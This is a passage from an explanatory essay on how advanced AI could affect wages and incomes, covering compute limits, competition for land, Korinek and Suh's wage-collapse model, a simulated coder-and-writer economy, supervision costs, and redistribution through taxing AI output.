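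This is more convincing for therapy than for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that spectators value an athlete's human struggle, which more compute can't supply. They don't think this would stop the economy from growing, since machines only need to do enough of the work for growth to continue. But it matters for wages, because the cost of compute doesn't limit pay for work that compute can't replace. What customers are willing to spend sets that pay instead.

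Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as the model assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013, and shrinking chip components will get harder as they approach atomic scale. They expected some tasks to need vastly more compute, such as the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI scored 16% in 2025 and the average person scored 62%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Their doubts about chip supply are still reasonable, but that test is no longer a reason to expect a long delay.

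### Competing for the same land and energy

Barnett, Restrepo and Smith disagree mainly about whether people and AI would compete for the same fixed resources. They wouldn't in Restrepo's main model, where only compute and human skill are scarce. Smith thinks they could, but that laws or the difficulty of making chips may keep AI from using up what people need. Barnett expects the competition to become severe eventually.

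Suppose a worker can earn at most $20 an hour, or $40,000 for a 2,000-hour year, and it takes a quarter of a hectare to grow one person's food. If a hectare rents for $1,000 a year, the land for that food costs $250. If data centres and solar farms push the rent up to $200,000, that land costs $50,000, and the worker can't afford to eat on the same wage.

Distant buyers have outbid residents for local resources before, on a smaller scale. Smith notes that agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Historians also think that growing cash crops worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions.

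In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman pressed Smith by email in March 2024 on why an owner who cared only about wealth would feed and house human workers instead of making more AI. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited how much AI could be made. Governments could also share out the wealth, perhaps by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend, so that people wouldn't need jobs. Without such limits or sharing, many people could become destitute if AI could replace every human skill. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit. If that is right, whether people could live on their wages would depend largely on politics.

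### A fall in wages before full automation

Wages might collapse while there were still some tasks that only people could do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines gradually take over more complex tasks. A unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour in any task it can do at all. Wages stay above what a machine earns only while the share of automated tasks is below

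K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. Suppose there are eleven equally important tasks, ten machines and one worker. If machines can do five of the tasks, there are two machines for each of those, while the worker has to cover the other six and is very scarce. If machines can do ten tasks, there is one machine for each, and the worker has only the eleventh to do. The worker is then no scarcer than a machine and earns no more than one, even though no machine can do that last task.

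In one of their examples, which has the same ratio of capital to labour, wages climb until machines do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. AI that surpassed people in every intellectual domain could have a similar effect even if robots were still clumsy, because accountants and lawyers would compete with nurses and builders for the remaining physical work.

More investment can prevent the fall, because the threshold rises as capital grows. Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race between automation and investment. When automation takes twenty years to reach every task, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In a third version, machines take over many tasks quickly but can't do some of them. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover after about nine years, once there is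 so much capital that workers are scarce again. But if 10% of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow.

The model is stronger evidence that wages could drop suddenly than of how far they would drop. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh have no particular justification for how they calculate the level at which wages settle, and that an equally reasonable method could give almost any answer. Wages would lose the premium that comes from scarcity, but they could still settle at a low or high level.

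Korinek and Suh also find that societies could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. This would work even if machines could do everything, but societies would give up some of the output that machines could have produced.

### Full employment on falling pay

Employment figures may not reveal how badly workers are doing. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, work through an invented economy of six coders, six writers, and two coordinators who are poor at coding and writing but help other people work together. Running one copy of an AI costs 1 unit, and anyone who doesn't take a job gets 0.25. Wages change as follows:

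| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Everyone still has a job when AI matches the average person, because teams of specialists can outperform copies of an AI that is mediocre at everything. In the last row, coders and writers still find work but earn 91% less than they did without AI. Coordinators now earn more than coders and writers, because AI is still no better than people at working in large groups.

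The outcome changes if people can get 1 unit without working and so refuse to work for less. As AI gets better at coordinating, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until firms made up only of AI become cheaper, and then they all lose their jobs at once. In another version, AI gradually gets better at coding and writing, and firms that employ both people and AI let their specialists go a few at a time. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. But they show how a fall in wages below subsistence might appear as unemployment where the law sets a minimum wage or the state pays benefits, since few people there would work for a wage they couldn't live on.

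Newman has pointed out that managing people who are slower than AI and make more mistakes also costs money. Employers would take that cost out of the workers' pay. Suppose an employer could replace a worker with $20 of compute an hour. If supervising the worker takes $5 of compute an hour and the worker's mistakes cost another $6, the employer will pay at most $9 an hour. If replacing the worker would cost only $8 an hour, the employer would lose $3 an hour by keeping the worker, even unpaid.

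Workers who cost more to manage than they produce would not be worth employing even without pay, contrary to Barnett's claim that a job can always exist for someone willing to accept a low enough wage, or none. They could still work for themselves, at a market stall or on a small farm, if they could afford the land.

### Low wages and low incomes

Even if wages fell below subsistence, people could still live well on other income. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare and expects that people could live on investments, government payments and charity. Trammell guesses that most people's income would eventually come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stayed high. Governments limit taxes on productive people partly because high taxes discourage work, but taxing the income from robots wouldn't make the robots work less.

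A small tax could replace a large loss of wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units today and pays 60 of them in wages. AGI then makes output 100 times larger, at 10,000 units, but total wages fall by half, to 30. A 1% tax on the remaining 9,970 units would raise about 100. If the government shared this out among workers, their total income would rise from 60 to about 130. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it.

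Whether people would receive the money depends on who controls it, and people may have less political leverage once nobody needs their work. The tax revenue would also go to the countries where AI companies operate or pay tax, and those countries might not share it with a garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory had closed. Barnett warns that people could lose their savings through expropriation or violent revolution. People who can earn a living can recover from such a loss, but if wages were below subsistence, anyone who lost everything would depend entirely on other people's help.
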